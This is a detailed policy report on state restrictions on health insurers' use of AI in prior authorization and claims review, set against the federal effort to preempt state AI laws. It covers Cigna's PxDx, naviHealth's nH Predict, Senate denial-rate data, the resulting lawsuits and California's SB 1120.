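# State Limits on AI in Health Insurance and the Federal Effort to Override State AI Laws

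## The dispute of February 2026 and how health insurers decide what to cover

Health insurers in the United States do not pay for everything a doctor orders. They review many treatments before the patient receives them and review the bills afterwards, now partly with software. Since 2024 several states, led by both Republicans and Democrats, have passed laws on how insurers may use artificial intelligence (AI) to refuse, delay or reduce coverage. President Donald Trump wants to stop most state regulation of AI, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order to that end.

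On 18 February 2026 a news story set the two efforts side by side. KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* placed Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and the Democratic-led government of Maryland on one side, with Trump and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, on the other. (The newsroom belongs to KFF, a nonprofit that studies health policy.)

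Trump argued in his order that the country is in "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that state rules hold American AI companies back. His administration was also testing AI in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people. DeSantis had proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" that would restrict the use of AI to process insurance claims and let a state regulator inspect the algorithms. Illinois and California had passed laws limiting AI in health insurance in 2024, and Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025. Republicans run Texas and Nebraska, Democrats run Maryland, Illinois and California, and in Arizona a Democratic governor signed a bill that a Republican legislature had passed. In North Carolina, Republican legislators took an interest in a bill with a sole-basis rule, which allows AI to assist a denial but not to be its only ground.

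On health insurers' use of AI, Newsom's record is closer to Maryland's than to Trump's. He signed a law that requires health insurers to apply their algorithms fairly, which is why California counts among the six states. But he moved closer to Trump's position by vetoing broader bills, including one that would have added mandates on how the technology must work and required disclosure of its use to regulators, clinicians and patients who ask. Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist, told KFF Health News that the governor probably wants to protect a state budget that relies on stock market gains from technology companies.

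The parties split this way partly because the issue joins two things many voters distrust, insurers and AI. It also puts Republican governors and legislators, in a field states have long regulated, at odds with a Republican president who wants one national policy. The interest groups took more predictable sides. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, supports state rules on insurers' AI, while AHIP, the insurers' trade group, wants a "consistent, national approach". Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly, objected that no federal rules were ready to replace the state ones, so the choice was between state regulation and none.

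Insurers also dispute what their software does. In January 2026 the chief executive of Cigna, David Cordani, told a House committee that AI is "never used for a denial". Yet Tahir and Norman reported in *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that executives of nearly every major insurer said in calls with Wall Street analysts this year that AI in coverage decisions would save them money. Both statements could be true, since a program that only speeds up approvals still saves staff time. Judging them requires knowing what happens between a doctor's order and an insurer's payment.

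### From the doctor's order to the last appeal

Health insurers often require prior authorization for services such as an MRI scan of the spine, which means they decide whether to cover the care before the patient gets it. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators work together, says in a paper on the practice that it is meant to promote safety, reduce unnecessary treatment and lower costs. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) cites studies in which prior authorization cut spending without hurting quality, but also notes that it can cause delays, wrongful refusals and paperwork.

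Insurers can use software to process a request before anyone reads it. In NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, insurers described programs that determine whether a service needs authorization, read faxed records, extract the relevant facts and check that the file is complete. Software can also approve requests. One insurer described a product from the vendor Cohere that looks for patterns in past requests reviewed by clinicians and estimates the probability that the new patient meets the standard of medical necessity. If the probability is above a set threshold, the request is approved. Another insurer wrote that its model either approves a request or sends it to a person, and is not intended to deny requests.

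Such a tool still has some bearing on denials, because it determines which patients face the kind of review that can end in one.

If the MRI request is not approved automatically, a nurse or doctor reviews it, perhaps with software that highlights passages in the record. Judging whether the care is medically necessary for this patient is called utilization review. If the insurer denies, delays, reduces or ends coverage on those grounds, it has made an adverse determination. In concurrent review, reviewers apply the same test during treatment, such as a long hospital stay.

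After the scan, the insurer reviews the claim and decides whether to pay the bill and how much. Insurers told the NAIC that they use AI in claims review to catch duplicate bills, flag possible fraud, recommend claims for approval and route expensive ones to human examiners. Among insurers that sell to small employers, 12 reported that they used AI for downcoding, planned to or were exploring it. Downcoding means paying a claim as if the provider had given a cheaper service than the one on the bill.

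Insurers can also deny a claim for non-medical reasons, such as when the plan excludes the service. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that almost all the state laws focus on utilization review and may not cover these administrative denials.

A patient who gets a refusal at either stage can file an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider. If that fails, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 gives people with private coverage the right to seek external review by an entity independent of the plan. Few people file even an internal appeal. Carroll (2025), in slides for a meeting of state insurance legislators, gave KFF's 2023 figures for Medicare Advantage, the form of Medicare that private insurers run. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed a little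 under one denial in ten. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower than 81.7%, because people presumably appeal the cases they expect to win. But with so few appeals, a mistaken initial denial will usually stand, whether a person or software made it.

Patients and hospitals have their own software. KFF describes tools that draft appeal letters from a patient's records and plan documents, and hospital systems that write up visits and can assign billing codes that bring in more money. Nobody yet knows how total costs change when insurers use such tools on one side and patients and hospitals use them on the other.

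### Rules, predictions and generated text

The word "AI" covers at least three different things in this process. A fixed rule is written in advance by a programmer. For example, it might approve an MRI if the record shows six weeks of physical therapy and otherwise send the request to a nurse. Anyone with access to the rule can see why it gave its result. A predictive model, such as Cohere's, learns from earlier cases and produces a score or a probability. It can learn patterns that no programmer thought of, but also old mistakes; Tahir and Norman cite Stanford researchers who warn about training AI on a system already full of wrongful denials. Generative AI produces new text, such as a summary of a patient's chart, and may omit or invent the fact that decides the case.

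State legislators have often written their laws to cover all three. California's restrictions apply to AI, algorithms and similar tools, and Illinois bars adverse determinations based solely on an "algorithmic automated process." The NAIC used a narrower definition for its survey, which left out scorecards and other fixed tables but counted some ordinary statistical regression as machine learning.

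So the meaning of an insurer's assurance about "AI" depends on how the insurer defines the term. A Cigna spokesperson told KFF Health News that the company's claims-denial process "is not powered by AI". That leaves open what other software does in the process, which is one of the issues in lawsuits against Cigna and other insurers.

### Who regulates which coverage

No single authority oversees all these decisions, and oversight depends largely on who bears the cost of care. In a fully insured plan, the insurer pays for care, and the state can regulate that insurer. In a self-insured plan, the employer pays the claims, often hiring an insurance company to process them, and the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) shields the plan from most state insurance law. The table draws mainly on KFF.

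| Coverage | Who bears the cost of care | Who regulates coverage decisions | Do state laws on insurers' AI apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully insured plans (individual or employer) | The insurer | State insurance regulators, above a federal minimum | Yes |
| Self-insured employer plans | The employer | US Department of Labor, under ERISA | Generally no |
| Medicaid managed care (private companies running the program for people with low incomes) | State and federal governments, which pay the companies | States, through contracts that federal officials review, and federal rules | Sometimes, depending on the state's law and contracts |
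| Medicare Advantage | The private insurer, out of federal payments | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency | Generally no |
| Traditional Medicare | The federal government | CMS | No |

Most workers with insurance through an employer are in self-insured plans. The same company may insure one employer's plan and only process claims for another's, so two people with the same insurer's name on their cards can have different protections against the same software.

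### How many insurers use AI, and for what

The best count so far comes from the NAIC survey, which 16 states conducted under their legal power to examine insurers. The survey was mandatory for companies that did business in one of those states and collected more than $250 million in premiums nationwide in 2023, and for companies that held a large share of a market in one of the states. Of the 93 companies that responded, 78 (84%) used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business. In *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, Humphreys (2025) reported that prior authorization ranked last of ten business areas for the share of AI already in live use, at 29%.

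Within prior authorization, many more companies reported an interest in AI for approvals than for denials:

| Market | Companies answering | Approvals: using, planning or exploring | Approvals: in live use | Denials: using, planning or exploring | Denials: in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 76 | 52 (68%) | 29 | 9 (12%) | 4 |
| Small employers | 66 | 47 (71%) | 33 | 7 (11%) | 5 |
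| Large employers | 64 | 45 (70%) | 31 | 5 (8%) | 3 |

People often overstate these figures. *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, from the National Health Law Program, a patient advocacy group, says roughly three in four plans use AI for approvals and about 8 to 12% use it to support denials. The NAIC's percentages for approvals are slightly lower, and both sets of figures include companies that were only planning or exploring AI use. Only 38% to 50% of companies were already using AI for approvals, and about 5% to 8% for denials. Even those numbers are uncertain, because when the NAIC asked about prior authorization as a whole, only 18 companies reported AI in production, fewer than had reported it for approvals alone.

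The gap between approvals and denials is consistent with what insurers say in public. AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield plans told regulators that AI would not deny care on grounds of medical necessity without a clinician's review, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards*. The National Health Law Program replied that the insurers' promises "largely repeat existing obligations". In the survey, 54 of 84 companies said none of their AI acts without human involvement, excluding some simpler statistical models.

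The companies reported these answers themselves, but the states promised not to use them to judge whether anyone had broken the law, which should have encouraged candor. The survey's age and scope seem to be more serious limits. Answers were due on 22 January 2025, almost two years ago, and products in this field change within months. The survey also covered only fully insured major medical and student plans, so it did not count AI in self-insured plans, Medicaid or Medicare Advantage. The best-known lawsuit over an insurer's algorithm arose in Medicare Advantage.

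### What the public thinks

Prior authorization is widely disliked, regardless of party. KFF (2026) polled 1,426 adults from 13 to 20 January 2026 and asked those with insurance how much of a burden they found various parts of getting care. HealthExec's *Patients cite prior authorization as top healthcare burden, KFF finds* quotes the item on prior authorization as "having to get insurance approval before you can get certain tests, treatments or medications". About a third (32%) called it a major burden and 37% a minor one. When KFF asked for the single biggest burden apart from cost, 34% chose prior authorization, compared with 19% for getting appointments, and it ranked first among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

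Estimates of how many insured adults have had care denied or delayed differ widely. In that January poll, 47% said this had happened to them in the past two years. In a much larger KFF survey, of 25,873 adults from 4 to 26 May 2026, 27% of insured adults reported a denial or delay in the past two years. KFF (2026) asked whether their insurance company had "denied coverage of a health care service, treatment, or medication that your doctor prescribed", and 22% said yes; 18% reported a delay. The two periods overlap by about twenty months, so the true rate could hardly have fallen from 47% to 27%. The May questions were part of a long survey shared with other organizations, and such differences in sample and setting probably explain most of the gap.

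There is less polling on AI itself, and the questions vary. In December 2025 Fox News found 63% of voters "very" or "extremely" concerned about AI in general, with majorities in both parties. YouGov's *Are Americans ready to trust AI with their health insurance* surveyed 1,181 insured adults in March 2025 about their trust in AI for various insurance tasks. Thirty percent trusted it to evaluate and approve claims, and 55% did not. More people trusted than distrusted it to suggest preventive care, but only by 43% to 41%.

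The most recent poll on denials covers only Michigan. Public Policy Polling surveyed 641 registered voters there on 26 and 27 June 2026, and 65% strongly supported a ban on health insurers using AI to deny claims, including 69% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 58% of Republicans. MIRS's *65% Of Michiganders Don't Want AI Used To Deny Insurance Claims* (2026) paraphrases the question without quoting it, and Progress Michigan, a progressive group that opposes such denials, paid for the poll. A neutral pollster might well have found weaker support. The proposed ban was also stricter than a sole-basis rule, which would let insurers use AI in denials as long as it was not the only ground.

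## Automated denials at UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana

Legislators who want to restrict insurers' AI mostly cite two programs. One is PxDx, which Cigna built to review claims. The other, naviHealth's nH Predict, forecasts how long an older patient will need care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth and Humana have both worked with naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. Patients have sued all three insurers.

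### Cigna's PxDx

In 2023, ProPublica, working with the news service The Capitol Forum, described Cigna's PxDx program (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") from internal documents and interviews with former employees. The program began as a response to the cost of denying claims. To deny a claim on medical grounds, an insurer would normally have a nurse screen it and a company doctor review it, which former executives said could cost a few hundred dollars. Spending that much to refuse a $200 test made no sense, so Cigna paid many small claims.

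In 2010 Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who advised insurers on savings. His team drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the illnesses that justified each one. When a bill comes in, a program checks the procedure against the diagnosis. If the pair is not on the list, the program marks the claim for denial and sends it to a Cigna medical director, a doctor who signs these denials in batches. Muney and former Cigna doctors said nobody opened the patient's file, and one of the doctors said 50 claims took 10 seconds.

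According to Cigna's records, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Three medical directors signed about 264,000 denials in two months.

Cigna kept adding to the list. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for in every case without review. Staff estimated that the change would produce over 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They also expected "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

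Such small savings are worthwhile only if a denial costs the insurer almost nothing and few patients challenge it. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with bone pain, appealed after Cigna denied coverage for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the blood test.

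This is strong evidence of how Cigna reviewed claims, but much weaker evidence of how often it decided them wrongly. Muney said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and ProPublica could not establish how many claims went through the program and were approved. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the review denies nobody care because it takes place after treatment. That is true of the treatment already given, but a patient who has just paid $350 for one test may well skip the next.

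Cigna has more recently said that its denial process "is not powered by AI", which is probably right if AI means software that learns from data. PxDx, as ProPublica described it, applies a fixed list that people wrote. But laws such as California's and Illinois's cover algorithms as well as AI, so the label may not matter much. A bigger problem for legislators is that a doctor signed every PxDx denial, so a law that requires only a human sign-off would not have stopped any of them. Maryland's insurance regulators, whose rules already required company doctors to be objective and flexible, told ProPublica that the process as described raised "some red flags".

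### From a predicted stay to a cut-off date

nH Predict deals with much larger sums. Post-acute care is the nursing and therapy that patients receive after leaving hospital, at home or in a facility. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), put the average stay in a skilled nursing facility at about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of visits at home. An insurer that moves a patient home a week early can save thousands of dollars.

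The estate of Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs suing over nH Predict give the fullest description of the tool in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). They say it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients, then gives an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

The plaintiffs' case concerns how UnitedHealth used the forecast, which could be useful for planning and does not by itself end anyone's coverage. Relying on reporting by the health news site STAT, they allege that the company set staff a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that it disciplined and fired employees who departed from the prediction. If so, the predicted end of a stay would in effect become the day payment stopped. On a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. Staff would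 have had more room if the target applied to an average over many patients, but still not much.

The subcommittee described one case that fits the allegation. A patient entered a skilled nursing facility in June 2019, and a naviHealth document projected 16.6 days of care based on "similar patients". The patient's lawyer said naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day. The reported timing closely matches the projection, but this is a single case that a lawyer had reason to bring forward.

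Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth covered his nursing-facility care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying that more days there were "not medically necessary". The plaintiffs say that his physical therapist's notes still recorded weakness and that his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

UnitedHealth denies nearly all of this. A naviHealth spokesperson said the model was not used for coverage determinations, The Hospitalist reported. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group also denies setting the 1% target, disciplining staff over it and failing to review Lokken's records.

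According to notes for an internal January 2022 presentation, a naviHealth care coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the notes are wrong if they suggest that the algorithm decided who got into a nursing facility.

### The Senate's denial rates

The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff collected more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. Together the three cover nearly 60% of people in Medicare Advantage. The staff also obtained each company's prior authorization denial rates for each kind of post-acute facility, figures that insurers do not have to report to regulators. These facilities include inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals, which treat people who remain critically ill for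 a long time.

| Insurer | Type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | Skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| | Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| | Long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana | Skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| | Inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
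| | Long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS | Skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| | Inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| | Long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for the three kinds of facility combined rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all medical care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period, so the increase did not show in the public figures.

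The table gives only limited support for attributing the rise to nH Predict, as many people have. It counts refusals to admit a patient, whereas the main complaint about nH Predict is that it cut short stays that had already begun. UnitedHealth has also told the court in a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals. If that is true, more than half of the company's post-acute denials in 2022 were for types of facility where naviHealth did not use nH Predict.

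The skilled nursing figures are more suggestive. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for these requests rose ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. But the rate had already tripled in 2020, before naviHealth took over. Humana had a contract with naviHealth from 2017, and its skilled nursing denial rate was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. CVS denied more of these requests than UnitedHealthcare or Humana in every year.

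The internal documents are better evidence of AI's effect than the denial rates are. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set the rest aside for staff. According to committee minutes, the test produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate". The company attributed the increase to evidence against approval that the first reviewers had missed. Clinicians still made the denials, so an insurer can truthfully say that its software never denies anything even if denials rise when the software is used. The minutes don't establish whether the extra denials were correct, as UnitedHealthcare believed.

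In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare group also discussed using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal. The group's stated aim was to make the right decision earlier. The Senate staff suspected that the company wanted to take more care only with patients who were likely to appeal, but the emails fit either explanation.

The subcommittee staff found no evidence of how far, if at all, Humana used automation to deny requests. They did find that Humana stressed to over 100 reviewers, in training sessions in late 2021, how expensive long-term acute care hospitals were. Its denial rate for those hospitals was 54% higher in 2022 than in 2020, but 2020 was a low point during the pandemic, and the increase over 2019 was only about 7%. Training people to refuse expensive care may work about as well as software does, and a law aimed at AI would not restrict it. The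 subcommittee called the data "troubling regardless" of whether technology or human discretion produced the denials.

### The 90% error rate

The most quoted figure about nH Predict is a 90% error rate, which Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs allege in the first paragraph of their complaint. They base it on a claim, made 13 pages later "upon information and belief", that appeals reverse over 90% of denials. Lawyers use that phrase for something their clients believe but cannot yet prove from their own knowledge. UnitedHealth responded that the number seems to relate to Medicare Advantage plans across the market, including other companies' plans.

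Even if the number is right for UnitedHealth, it covers only the denials that somebody appealed. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them and 90 of those appeals succeed. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, at least 90 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. Nobody has checked the other 900, so the error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. It is probably well below 90%, because people tend to appeal when they have a good case, but some patients with a good case are too sick to pursue it.

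Reversals are also an imperfect sign of error, as the American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* points out. On appeal, the patient's doctor may send records that the insurer had never seen. Insurers may also reverse denials for strategic reasons. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth usually pays or defaults when a case reaches a federal administrative law judge, to keep its methods out of court. If so, that would raise the reversal rate whether or not the denials were justified.

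None of this measures the forecast's accuracy, which would require comparing the predicted days with the days patients turned out to need, including patients whose coverage UnitedHealth never cut.

The complaint's other well-known figure, that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal, is even less reliable. It comes from a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, not Medicare plans. In Medicare Advantage, about a tenth of prior authorization denials are appealed, which is still low enough for the plaintiffs' broader point to hold.

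Several of the named plaintiffs lost their appeals. Glennette Kell, who could not walk after leg surgery, won her first appeal on 27 September 2023, but UnitedHealth had sent her a second denial the day before, and the same outside reviewer later sided with the company. Carol Clemens lost her appeal, went home on 3 January 2024 and was in hospital with a brain bleed six days later. These cases are hard to reconcile with a 90% reversal rate and may also be a reason to doubt that the appeals system catches most bad denials.

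### Where the lawsuits stand

The case against UnitedHealth is the best documented, and it is now narrower than its publicity suggests. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the federal court in Minnesota dismissed several state-law claims because federal law preempts them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith continue. He also excused the plaintiffs from first going through all of Medicare's appeals because waiting could harm many patients, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department.

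Both surviving claims depend on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that UnitedHealth let software make decisions the company had promised to leave to people, but they do not have to prove that nH Predict was inaccurate.

UnitedHealth asked to begin with whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases, and to open its wider files only if they got past that stage. The court refused in September 2025, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, then required the company to hand over documents on:

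- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted from it and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions
- how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make post-acute care recommendations
- what its internal AI Review Board said about the tool
- government investigations of its use of AI in post-acute care

UnitedHealth may withhold nH Predict's source code and data, and the rules and medical guidelines it is based on. The plaintiffs should still learn a good deal about how the company used the tool, but they may find it hard to test whether its predictions were accurate.

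There has been no trial, and as of September 2026 the court had not decided whether to certify a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to request certification and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Shannon Elkins, the magistrate judge who manages the case, has since given the plaintiffs another month to name their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest of the schedule, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September.

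At the same hearing she allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defenses to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally will not award damages that amount to second-guessing a price regulators have accepted. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs say they now seek the "price premium" that members paid for their plans as a result of the company's use of nH Predict. If the defense succeeds, they could prove the breach and still recover little under that theory of damages.

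Humana faces a similar suit in Kentucky. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2024), Joanne Barrows and four other plaintiffs challenge the use of nH Predict as a process, "and not the denial of any individual claim". A judge let the case go forward in August 2025, according to Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website about AI litigation.

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley sued Cigna over PxDx in California in 2023, arguing that a 1.2-second review cannot be "thorough, fair, and objective," as state rules require, The Hospitalist reported. In February 2026, Cigna was still defending itself against litigation over its denials.

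In 2023 the US Department of Labor sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that administers self-insured plans for employers, over bulk denials. It alleged that UMR had denied emergency-room claims based on diagnosis codes and denied urine drug tests without considering whether each patient needed one. The case was later settled. States can do little about self-insured plans, but the department could sue under ERISA, and it did not need to show that UMR had used AI.

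### What the insurers say

Cigna's David Cordani told the House Ways and Means Committee in January 2026 that AI is never used for a denial. Executives of UnitedHealth and other large insurers also testified, and they either denied using the most advanced technology to refuse requests and claims or avoided the subject, according to KFF Health News. These answers are consistent with almost everything above, since PxDx is arguably not AI, UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, and clinicians issued the extra denials in the 2021 test.

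In June 2025, the industry pledged that a clinician would review every medical denial. The pledge is voluntary, and a federal rule already required such review for Medicare Advantage plans. The pledge also doesn't specify how long a clinician must spend on each denial, and review means little if a doctor signs 50 denials in 10 seconds without reading the files.

Insurers have a stronger case when they say that software speeds up approvals. UnitedHealthcare's committee heard in 2021 that a tool that points reviewers to relevant evidence saved six to ten minutes per request. In February 2026, Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, announced a prior authorization system that it said would speed up approvals. Faster approval helps a patient waiting in hospital for a place in a nursing facility, and laws that delayed it would do harm.

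But most of the savings come from denials. In October 2022 CVS estimated that automating as many as 174,000 approvals of hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs. It attributed $2.5 billion in savings on medical care to 225,000 denials of such admissions. That is about $76 for each automated approval and $11,000 for each denial.

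## The first state laws: California, Illinois, Arizona, Nebraska and Texas

When California legislators took up insurers' use of software in 2024, they had two models from 2023. One was a federal rule on how Medicare Advantage plans reach decisions about patients. The other was a bulletin on how insurers manage their AI, which the NAIC had written for state insurance regulators to adopt.

### The federal rule and the regulators' bulletin

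Under the 2023 regulations and further guidance in 2024, a Medicare Advantage plan cannot use an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances to decide whether care is medically necessary. A health care professional must also review any denial on medical grounds, according to KFF. A plan may therefore still use a forecast like nH Predict's, but if the forecast is 17 days, the plan can't stop paying on the 17th day without considering whether the patient is ready to go home.

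The 2023 rule contains much less about bias. In 2024 the federal government proposed further regulations on bias and discrimination in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize them. KFF cites a study of algorithms that used health care costs to estimate patients' needs. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose costs are often lower because they have less access to care. An algorithm like that could consider each patient's own record and still treat some groups worse, so the rule alone might not stop it.

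The NAIC bulletin is much broader but requires less. It applies to every kind of insurance that states regulate and to everything from pricing to fraud detection. States that adopt it tell insurers that decisions affecting consumers must comply with existing insurance law even when AI makes or supports them. They also expect insurers to have written policies on AI and controls on its risks, and they can ask how an insurer or its vendor built and tested a model. By early April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on the bulletin.

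The bulletin does not ban automated denials. An insurer could deny claims using software and meet most of the bulletin's requirements by documenting the process thoroughly, unless another law in the state specified who must make the decision.

### California's SB 1120

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, had bipartisan support. Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Enacts Oversight on AI in Health Insurance Decisions* (2024), and it took effect in January 2025.

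California already reserved medical denials for physicians and other qualified professionals before SB 1120. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), an AI system, algorithm or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide medical necessity, and they must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The statute is broader than the ban described in West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health* (2025), which covered only denials made solely on the basis of AI.

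That last requirement is probably the most important part of the law because it specifies work the reviewer has to do. The bulk signing that ProPublica described at Cigna would not meet it.

The same sentence probably leaves automatic approvals legal. It refers back to an older provision that covers only denials and modifications, and the ban on software decisions does not mention approvals. Read literally, though, the sentence might also stop software from approving care, since an approval is also a determination of medical necessity. Whether automatic approvals are legal matters a great deal to insurers, which have promised to answer at least 80% of prior authorization requests in real time by 2027.

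**The data a tool may use.** A tool must base its determination on the patient's clinical history, the circumstances the treating provider has described and other relevant information in the record, "as applicable". It may not rely solely on a "group dataset", a term the law does not define. A program like PxDx, which only matches a procedure to a diagnosis, would have trouble meeting this standard. It is harder to say whether a forecast like nH Predict's would meet it. The insurer could argue that the tool starts from the patient's own diagnosis, age and physical function, and the patient could reply that the predicted number of days comes entirely from other people's stays. State law generally doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage, where the nH Predict lawsuits arose, but an insurer could use a similar tool in a plan that California regulates.

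**Fairness.** The tool may not discriminate "directly or indirectly" in violation of state or federal law, and the insurer must apply it "fairly and equitably", including by following any applicable federal health regulations and guidance. The word "indirectly" could matter for tools like the cost-based algorithms, which were unfair to Black patients without using information about race, because their data reflected unequal access to care. The reference to federal guidance adds less protection than it might have, because the Trump administration did not finalize the 2024 proposals on bias.

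Two California agencies may inspect an insurer's tool: the Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates most of the state's health plans, and the Department of Health Care Services, which runs Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program. The first must also cover compliance in its reports on periodic on-site surveys of each plan. Insurers must describe in written policies how they use and oversee their tools. They must file these policies with the regulator and give them to anyone who asks, but this does not entitle the public to see the algorithm.

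**Periodic review.** Insurers must periodically review a tool's performance, use and outcomes, and revise it "to maximize accuracy and reliability". The law doesn't specify how often to review a tool or how to measure its accuracy, and it doesn't require insurers to publish the results. An insurer could measure accuracy by how often its doctors agree with the tool, but doctors who rarely open the file would agree with most recommendations, even bad ones. Comparing the tool's recommendations with the results of appeals would be more informative, although few patients appeal.

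Under the law, a tool also must not "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee". This wording is so broad that it is hard to know what it adds, since almost any wrongful delay harms someone.

**Penalties.** After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the director of the Department of Managed Health Care can fine a plan for each failure to comply, and can also use other remedies. A willful violation by a health plan is a crime. The provision doesn't specify the size of the fines. The director's powers predate SB 1120; the California State Assembly's *SB 1120* analysis lists the power to impose penalties as existing law. Fines could add up quickly for an insurer that denies claims in batches if the department treated every denial as a separate failure.

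Older parts of the same statute may help patients as much as the new ones. A plan reviewing ongoing care must not stop it until the plan has notified the treating provider and the provider has agreed to a suitable care plan. A plan's denial letter to the doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial.

### The bills Newsom vetoed

KFF Health News reported that Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on insurers' use of AI but did not name it. The best match seems to be AB 512, by Assembly Member John Harabedian, which Newsom vetoed in the autumn of 2025.

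If that is the bill, the veto had almost nothing to do with AI. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 512* (2025) contains a long list of AI rules, but they came from SB 1120 and were already in force. AB 512 reprinted them because it amended the same section of the state code. The bill would have changed how long insurers have to answer a request. For requests submitted electronically, the limit would have fallen from five business days to three, and from 72 hours to 24 in urgent cases.

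Newsom's message, in the California Legislature's *AB 512 (Harabedian)* (2025), does not mention AI. He wrote that the shorter deadlines "may inadvertently increase the number of denials" and force plans to decide with incomplete or inaccurate information. The worry about information is not very convincing, because the deadline starts to run only when the plan has the information it reasonably needs and has asked for. The worry about denials is more plausible. An insurer with a day to answer might well deny a request it would have approved after a longer look, and it would have another reason to let software do the first reading.

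A second vetoed bill, AB 682 by Assembly Member Liz Ortega, would have required insurers to report how many claims they denied and why. They would also have had to report how many of those denied claims AI or another predictive algorithm had processed or reviewed at any point, according to the bill text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 682 (Health Care Coverage Reporting 2025)* (2025).

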